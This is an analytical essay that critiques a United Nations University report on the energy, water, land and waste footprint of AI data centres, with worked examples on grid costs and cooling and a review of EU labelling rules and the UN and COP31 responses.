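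An ordinary user in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in a data centre abroad, while the people who live near the data centre bear the local burden. The quality may be worse, because leading models work best in English and Chinese. Even so, this is a real benefit to countries that bear almost none of that burden, and the United Nations University report gives it little weight.

Building locally is slow and only partly solves the problem. Cassava, a company founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, planned five data centres across Africa for $500 million and expected them to meet 10 to 20% of the region's demand for AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed out that many places in Africa lack reliable electricity, which is a reason to doubt that a data centre should be the first new customer. Hawkins and colleagues write that attracting data centres makes a country's supply of computing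 power more secure but also increases its use of energy, water and land.

Nirmal Nair, an electrical engineer at the University of Auckland, thinks New Zealand should accept that trade-off. He told the Science Media Centre that the country should build AI data centres with confidence, so that it doesn't become isolated and can provide AI services to its Pacific neighbours. He noted that Canada, France, Sweden and Switzerland, which also have low-carbon electricity, are among the report's leading hosts, while New Zealand is not. Nair disclosed that he advises an AI start-up working on power systems.

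Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, told the same organisation that the burden falls hardest on the communities least likely to benefit. His example is Southland, where the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu ki Murihiku has assessed the effects of very large data centres. Besides fresh water use, the tribe identified air pollution, noise, loss of wetlands and disturbance of sacred sites. A carbon, water or land footprint would include few of these effects.

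Nair and Keegan can both be right, because Nair is thinking of what the country would gain and Keegan of the people who would live nearby. A good answer to Nair's argument would therefore have to include something for those people.

Wealthier countries also worry about missing out. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the major AI data centres in Europe that companies have publicly reported appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic. An Irish industry lobbyist argues that slow grid connections are deterring developers and putting the country's technology sector at risk (The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026)). The lobbyist's clients would gain from faster connections, but the worry has some basis because developers who are short of power can go elsewhere.

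### Minerals and electronic waste

AI hardware needs lithium, cobalt, rare earths and gallium, which is mainly a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Aczel and colleagues write that companies often mine such minerals in places with weak environmental protection. This fairly describes parts of the industry, but they don't estimate how much of the mining is for AI. Most lithium and cobalt goes into batteries for cars and consumer electronics, so the damage from a given mine can't all be attributed to AI.

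The division between countries that have computing power and countries that supply minerals is also less clear than the report suggests. China is the second-largest host of AI computing and dominates the refining of rare earths and gallium. The report's photograph of a worker dismantling electronic waste in the open air is from Guiyu, China.

The report cites no source for the estimate of up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. The figure matches the highest scenario in a 2024 study by Peng Wang and colleagues in the journal Nature Computational Science. They modelled the servers that generative AI would need under four rates of growth. They estimated between 0.4 and 2.5 million tonnes of waste in 2030, and a total of between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030. They also found that reusing parts, extending the life of servers and similar measures could cut the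 waste by 16 to 86%.

The highest figure in the range, 2.5 million tonnes, is six times the lowest. The report gives it as "up to" 2.5 million tonnes, but the press release's list of key numbers omits "up to" and calls the figure "projected".

A rough check suggests that the top figure of 2.5 million tonnes discarded in 2030 would be hard to reach. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual survey of AI, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of those chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so if all that capacity were in such servers, they would weigh around 280,000 tonnes. The top figure is about nine times that weight. Racks, cables and batteries would add to the weight, and capacity has been more than tripling each year, so the figure isn't impossible. But newer chips do more computing per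 kilogram, and I would treat 2.5 million tonnes as an upper limit.

The world already discards over 60 million tonnes of electronics a year. Even the top estimate for AI would be about 4% of that, though a small share can still do serious harm where people burn or dismantle equipment without protection. It is more useful to ask where retired AI servers go. They are expensive and belong to a few large companies, which could track them much more easily than anyone can track old phones. The press release says much of the waste ends up in low-income countries, but the report has no data on shipments of AI hardware.

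### Jobs, taxes and electricity bills

Aczel and colleagues name jobs and tax revenue among the benefits to host countries but don't quantify either. Construction employs many people for a few years, but a finished data centre needs few permanent staff for its size. Tax revenue can matter more to a town than jobs. By Masley's comparison, data centres bring in about 50 times as much tax per gallon of water as Arizona's golf courses. The gain is smaller where a government has waived taxes to attract the project, as many American states do with sales tax on data centre equipment.

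Ireland's gain from data centres is hard to isolate from the total tax their operators pay. Several of these companies also have large offices in Dublin and pay tax in Ireland on profits from much of Europe. If the data centres were elsewhere, Ireland might keep some of that revenue and lose some.

Electricity bills can move in either direction. Much of a bill pays for power lines and other fixed costs, which all customers share. Suppose a grid costs €1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, so that each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of grid costs. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand:

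| New grid costs per year | Grid cost per kWh, if everyone shares it equally |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 cents |
| €200 million | 10 cents |
| €400 million | 11.7 cents |

Households gain from a data centre if the grid has spare capacity. If it doesn't, they lose unless the regulator charges the data centre for the lines it needs. Electricity prices follow a similar pattern, because extra demand costs little to meet when there are idle power stations and a great deal when there are none.

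American evidence fits this pattern. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in the eastern United States, calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025/26. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it. Many grids had spare capacity between 2019 and 2024, so the Berkeley finding offers limited reassurance about future prices.

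A September 2026 report suggested that Irish consumers pay disproportionately more for electricity than large data centres do (The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026)). Part of such a gap can be fair. Households need many small local lines, and a grid has to be large enough for peak demand. Household demand jumps in winter, according to the CSO, while data centres use a steady amount all year. But data centres have caused most of the growth in Irish demand, so they should bear most of the cost of the grid expansion it requires. Checking whether they do requires a breakdown of who caused each new line and who is paying for it, which prices per kilowatt-hour don't show.

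### What would measure the distribution

The authors' national averages can't answer a question about neighbours. For each large data centre, someone would have to set the local costs beside the local gains:

- **Electricity:** metered use, the cost of new lines and power stations built for the site, and the part of that cost that other customers pay.
- **Water:** monthly withdrawal and consumption, the source, and what other users could draw in the driest month.
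- **Air and noise:** the hours that gas turbines and backup generators run, with measurements at the nearest homes.
- **Local income:** tax paid after exemptions, and permanent jobs held by people who already lived in the area.

Regulators would also have to estimate what would have happened without the data centre. If a factory would have taken the same water, or the grid needed the new power line anyway, the data centre isn't solely responsible for the impact.

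Measuring how costs and benefits are divided between countries would require different records. Customs data could show the weight and destination of retired servers, and chip makers could publish where their minerals come from. Cloud companies know which countries their customers are in, so they could report how much of each site's work serves people abroad. Surveys of researchers and start-ups could compare what they pay for an hour of computing, how long they wait for it, and what they give up when they can't get it.

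Ireland has begun reporting how much electricity its data centres use. The Central Statistics Office publishes quarterly figures once a year. But its source data don't label data centres, so its statisticians have to identify them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and examining the largest customers. A simple label on each electricity account would be a better way to identify them.

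## Putting data centres into energy and water planning

Aczel and colleagues want governments to plan for data centres as they plan for other heavy users of electricity, water and land. Their recommendations are broadly sensible but set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. Several governments have written rules that include them. But only about a third of eligible sites reported in the first round of Europe's compulsory disclosure scheme. Regulators who control grid connections have more leverage, because a developer who needs power has a reason to comply.

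### What the authors ask for

The authors base their "responsible AI ecosystem" on six principles:

- Transparency: companies publish their energy use and the footprints that follow from it, in a comparable form.
- Efficiency by design: developers build models and systems that need less energy.
- Equity and justice: people with few resources, or with carbon-, water- or land-intensive grids, don't carry an unfair share of the burden.
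- Lifecycle responsibility: companies answer for their hardware from the mine to the scrapyard.
- Global cooperation: countries agree on methods, disclosure and safeguards.
- Sustainable use: people choose a smaller model or an ordinary search where that will do.

They then give each group its own tasks.

| Who | What the authors ask | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Include AI in energy and climate plans, require footprint reports, buy low-footprint products, steer sites away from water-stressed or high-carbon regions | Which sites must report, by when, and how much water stress rules a site out |
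| AI developers | Report training and everyday use separately, make small models and low-resolution output the default | Who checks the figures |
| Data centre operators and utilities | Screen sites for environmental impact, assess cumulative effects, protect nearby communities | Whether a bad result can stop a project |
| Investors | Treat electricity, carbon, water and land as financial risks | What level of risk is too high |
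| Users and organisations | Pick the lightest tool for the task, set energy or token budgets | How large the budgets should be |
| International bodies | Agree on common measurements, help countries that lack AI computing | Which body leads, and by when |

The recommendations on reporting are the most concrete. A regulator could already design a form that separates training from everyday use. The report also calls for mandatory disclosure and for communities to have "enforceable" rights to information, consultation and complaint, but it doesn't say who would enforce them. Some vagueness is fair in a document written for every country, since a limit that suits Ireland may not suit Kenya. Still, the report could have suggested a starting point, such as the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold the European Union has used since 2023.

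Even with a threshold, the reporting request would omit data that regulators can't calculate themselves. The authors want companies to disclose energy use and the "resulting" carbon, water and land footprints. A regulator who knows a site's electricity use and location can already calculate those footprints, but can't work out how much water the site takes from the local supply, or in which months. The authors say that policy must deal with on-site cooling, but their transparency principle doesn't ask for this figure. A useful standard would add monthly water readings and the land that the site and its new power lines occupy.

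### How a planner could do it

Any plan has to start with a forecast, and applications for grid connections are a poor one. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, or ask for more power than they will use. A planner can discount the applications:

expected demand = requested power × chance that the project goes ahead × share of the power it will use

Suppose a grid operator has applications for 10,000 megawatts. Projects under construction account for 1,000 and have a 90% chance of completion. Another 3,000 have land and a deposit, and a 50% chance. The other 6,000 are little more than enquiries, with a 10% chance. The expected demand is 3,000 megawatts, or 2,100 if sites typically use 70% of what they ask for. An operator who built enough for every application would build nearly five times the capacity needed, and other customers might pay for the excess.

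The percentages are guesses until the operator has some history, so it helps to make speculative proposals expensive. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's service area to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. The utility's list of proposed data centres then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects that dropped off may have moved to another state, but many were probably never serious.

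Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, addresses duplicate applications for grid connections. A developer who wants 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. Newly connected sites must also be able to cut their electricity use in a grid emergency.

Water planners need a different forecast, one that estimates how much water a river, aquifer or utility can spare in its driest month. If a town can spare six million litres a day in that month, three data centres that would each use three million will each pass an individual review, but together they exceed the limit by half. A *cumulative impact assessment* adds up the water use of all existing and proposed users before anyone approves the next one. The United Nations University report is right to call for this assessment, which is probably its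 most useful recommendation for a dry region.

The UNU report's advice on siting needs more care. Many dry places are excellent for solar power, so a rule against building in water-stressed regions could push data centres towards wetter places with dirtier electricity. A planner could instead allow a site in a dry region on condition that it evaporates no drinking water.

### A 100-megawatt data centre

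A hypothetical data centre has computing equipment that draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 876 gigawatt-hours a year. In this example, cooling and other overheads add 20% if the site evaporates water, and 30% if it uses a closed loop and releases the heat through dry coolers, which work like a car radiator. The evaporative site uses 1.8 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour delivered to the computers, the average cited earlier.

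| | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop with dry coolers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (GWh a year) | 1,051 | 1,139 |
| On-site water (million litres a year) | 1,577 | close to 0 |
| Water for electricity, at the report's world average (million litres) | 10,400 | 11,300 |
| Water for electricity, if gas plants supply it (million litres) | 1,050 | 1,140 |
| Carbon, if gas plants supply it (tonnes CO2e) | 515,000 | 558,000 |

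By the report's method, which leaves out on-site water, the closed loop raises the water footprint by about 870 million litres. With on-site water included, the closed loop has the smaller footprint under either assumption about the electricity. It takes 4.3 million litres a day less from the local supply, enough for about 33,000 people at the typical Dutch home use of 130 litres per person a day. But it uses 88 gigawatt-hours more electricity, which on a gas-fired grid adds 43,000 tonnes of CO2e.

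Saving water this way takes about 56 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre, while desalinating seawater takes only three or four. An operator on the coast, or near a sewage works with water to spare, could therefore do better for the climate by evaporating desalinated or recycled water than by giving up evaporation. This result depends on the ten-point difference in overheads, but desalination would still use far less electricity if the difference were only five points. Operators in inland towns with no spare wastewater don't have this option.

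The water authority could attach these conditions to a permit:

- **A daily limit for the driest month.** If half of the year's evaporation falls in the three hottest months, the evaporative site needs 8.6 million litres a day then, twice its annual average. The town with six million to spare would have to refuse, or require dry coolers for part of the load.
- **A drought schedule.** When the river falls below a set level, the site cuts its withdrawal by a quarter. At a lower level it stops evaporating water altogether.
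- **A source.** The site uses treated wastewater wherever the town has enough.
- **Public meter readings.** Residents can see monthly withdrawal and consumption.

Suppose the dry-cooled site needs 140 megawatts on a hot afternoon. The grid operator could guarantee 100 and supply the other 40 only when the grid has capacity to spare. If the operator withheld the 40 megawatts for 100 hours a year, the site would lose four gigawatt-hours, less than 0.4% of its annual use. During those hours, the site could pause a training run, send requests to another region or draw on batteries. It could also start diesel generators, so the permit should limit their hours.

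Ireland's 80% rule for new renewable power would require more. The dry-cooled site would have to add 911 gigawatt-hours a year, the output of nearly 350 megawatts of wind turbines if they produce 30% of their maximum on average.

The two authorities also need to coordinate, and a hot drought is a better argument for joint planning than any of the global totals. The water authority's schedule would force an evaporative site to switch to dry coolers, if it has them. Its electricity use would then rise by perhaps 20 megawatts in the same week that air conditioners push demand on the grid to its peak. A grid operator who had planned for 120 megawatts would be unprepared. Cutting the computing load would solve both problems, since less computing uses less power and gives off less heat.

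### Europe's attempt at disclosure

The European Union has gone furthest towards the reporting that the United Nations University report calls for. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive made reporting compulsory for data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts, according to the European Commission, and a 2024 regulation set out what operators must report.

In the first round of reporting, about 770 EU data centres submitted data, roughly 36% of those eligible, according to *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, an article from IIR, a refrigeration research organisation. The 87% in the title therefore covers only the data centres that reported.

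Many operators did not have sufficient or accurate data in the first round of reporting, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Others had the data but withheld it. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data centre industry, found that several of the largest cloud companies had refused to report. They had also told their landlords not to report on any building where the cloud company was the only tenant.

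These companies fear that their figures will become public. The Commission assured operators in February 2025 that its database was confidential, but the Netherlands had passed a law to publish the data and posted all the 2024 forms. Grid planners can work with confidential figures, but residents can't see them, so a government that wants public scrutiny has to overrule the companies' objection or accept less detail.

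Governments have also fallen short. A report criticised Ireland for struggling to set up the systems needed to collect the information, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. Lynn Boylan, an Irish member of the European Parliament, called it "outrageous" that a country with so many data centres had failed at the reporting stage. Ireland has strict conditions for connecting new data centres, so its weakness is in collecting information on existing ones.

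### Labels and minimum standards

As its next step, the Commission proposed a common rating scheme in September 2026 for data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, with labels like those on refrigerators. The scheme covers energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, clean generation on site, and the ability to reduce demand when the grid is short of power, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have two months to scrutinise the rules before they take effect. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028. This work began well before the UN report, so it is not a response to the report.

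The energy grade depends on *power usage effectiveness*, a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), gave an A to sites with a ratio of 1.15 or less and a G to those above 1.9. The Commission published a revised draft in July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, so the final boundaries may differ.

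On the March scale, the evaporative site in the example above would get a B for energy, and the dry-cooled site a C. The draft grades water separately, which is sensible because the site that takes more water from the local supply would otherwise get the better grade.

The ratio can also get worse when computers become more efficient, and the water grade doesn't correct for this. If new servers do the same work with half the electricity, the computers' demand might fall from 100 megawatts to 50. If overheads fall only from 20 megawatts to 15, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.3 and the site drops from B to C, although its total demand has fallen from 120 megawatts to 65. This happens because the grade compares overheads with the computers' electricity use and doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do.

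*EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) criticises how the rating scheme treats green certificates, which companies can buy without adding any clean power to the grid.

A label only informs buyers and neighbours, whereas minimum standards would rule out the worst-performing data centres. The Commission is consulting on such standards until 14 December, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). It plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, before the end of the 24-month supporting study that began in early 2026. The Parliament and member states would then have to agree on the proposal, which usually takes a year or more.

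Even strict standards would not cap total electricity use, and the EU doesn't intend them to. It aims to triple its data centre capacity. If capacity tripled while the average ratio improved from 1.4 to 1.2, electricity use would still rise to about 2.6 times its present level.

### The response from the UN

The clearest official response to the report came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In a speech on 23 June, he warned that by 2030 data centres could use more power than all but five countries, as The Straits Times' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026) reported. This ranking matches the report's, and he also used its comparison with the water needs of Sub-Saharan Africa. He asked companies to disclose their environmental costs and to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. According to United Nations University, Madani called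 the initiative "a gift" to the industry because it gave companies a chance to act before they had to.

The 2030 target has drawn more criticism than the call for disclosure. Michael Thomas, founder of the market research company Cleanview, told Axios (*UN's renewable-powered AI goal meets physical reality*, 2026) that the target could not be met because most of the world's grids would have to decarbonise in less than five years. A UN spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, replied that the goal reflected the urgency of the climate crisis, and that renewables were among the quickest and cheapest ways to add supply in much of the world. Renewables could be among the quickest sources to add and still not decarbonise most grids by 2030.

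The target also does not fit well with the report that inspired it. Renewable energy excludes nuclear power but includes bioenergy. Nuclear power helps to make all three of France's footprints smaller than Britain's, while bioenergy needs the most land. A company could therefore meet the target by burning wood and still fail the test that Aczel and colleagues propose. Dujarric said the initiative did not mean to prescribe or exclude governments' energy choices, which reduces the conflict but leaves companies unsure what counts towards the target.

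Governments had a chance to go further at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. On 16 November, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, launched a pledge on AI and the climate. ITU (2026) announced that signatories were committing to "measurable actions", but COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* describes its aims as voluntary and creates "no new obligations".

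Governments that sign the pledge can choose to make further commitments. One is to "progressively request" environmental data from AI providers, and another is to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on zero- or low-emission energy, a wording that would allow nuclear power. Neither commitment has a date. The pledge also covers who pays for new transmission lines, which the UN report barely discusses. It refers to a 2026 ITU guideline for assessing AI's environmental impact, which is at least a first version of the common method that Aczel and colleagues ask for.

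The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, but only nine came from countries. South Korea was the only large user of AI among those countries, and China's Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The pledge stays open for signature until the next conference, at the end of 2027. The United States did not attend the talks.

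Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If it meets that target but its electricity use grows to 2.9 times the 2019 level, its emissions from electricity will be the same as in 2019.

Water equipment suppliers were more welcoming. In WaterWorld's *UN study raises alarm over AI's growing water and energy footprint*, Snehal Desai of Xylem, a water technology company, said the answer was more water reuse, less leakage and better-managed infrastructure. Xylem would profit from all three, but the advice is sound for a town whose pipes lose more water than a data centre would use.

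### Prices, limits or disclosure first

Scrimgeour and others who think ordinary water law can cope have a good case when it comes to cooling. At six US cents per kilowatt-hour, the dry-cooled site in the example would spend about $5.3 million a year on extra electricity. Leaving aside equipment costs, dry cooling would save money once water cost more than $3.33 per cubic metre. A utility that charged the full cost of scarce water in a dry summer could therefore lead the operator to choose dry cooling without any special rule for AI.

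But water prices can only affect use where someone charges them. Many farmers and companies pump groundwater for little more than the cost of the electricity, and some towns have secretly agreed to supply data centres with water. Plausible water prices also wouldn't change whether a company builds a data centre at all, because 100 megawatts of AI computers cost billions of dollars.

Gröger and Knott want firmer limits on the companies, and Singapore has tried a similar approach. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It resumed with a competition that had strict efficiency requirements, and in 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders. A second competition, for at least 200 megawatts, opened in December 2025. The government has kept control of growth on a small island with little room for renewable power. But developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the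 strait, where coal supplies more of the electricity, so a limit that protects one country's grid and water may raise emissions elsewhere.

Madani puts measurement first because "we cannot properly manage what we do not measure". But setting up measurement can take years. In Europe, the first labels will come in 2027, four years after the 2023 directive. At 15% growth a year, data centres' electricity use rises by three quarters in that time. If governments wait for complete data before setting conditions, most of the sites they want to influence will already have permits.

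As a condition of connecting a data centre, a grid operator can already require hourly electricity data, and a water authority can require monthly meter readings. A company that would ignore an EU questionnaire is unlikely to refuse if that would leave its finished data centre without power. These conditions don't cover sites that are already running. For those, regulators would need fines or the threat of a smaller supply when the contract comes up for renewal.
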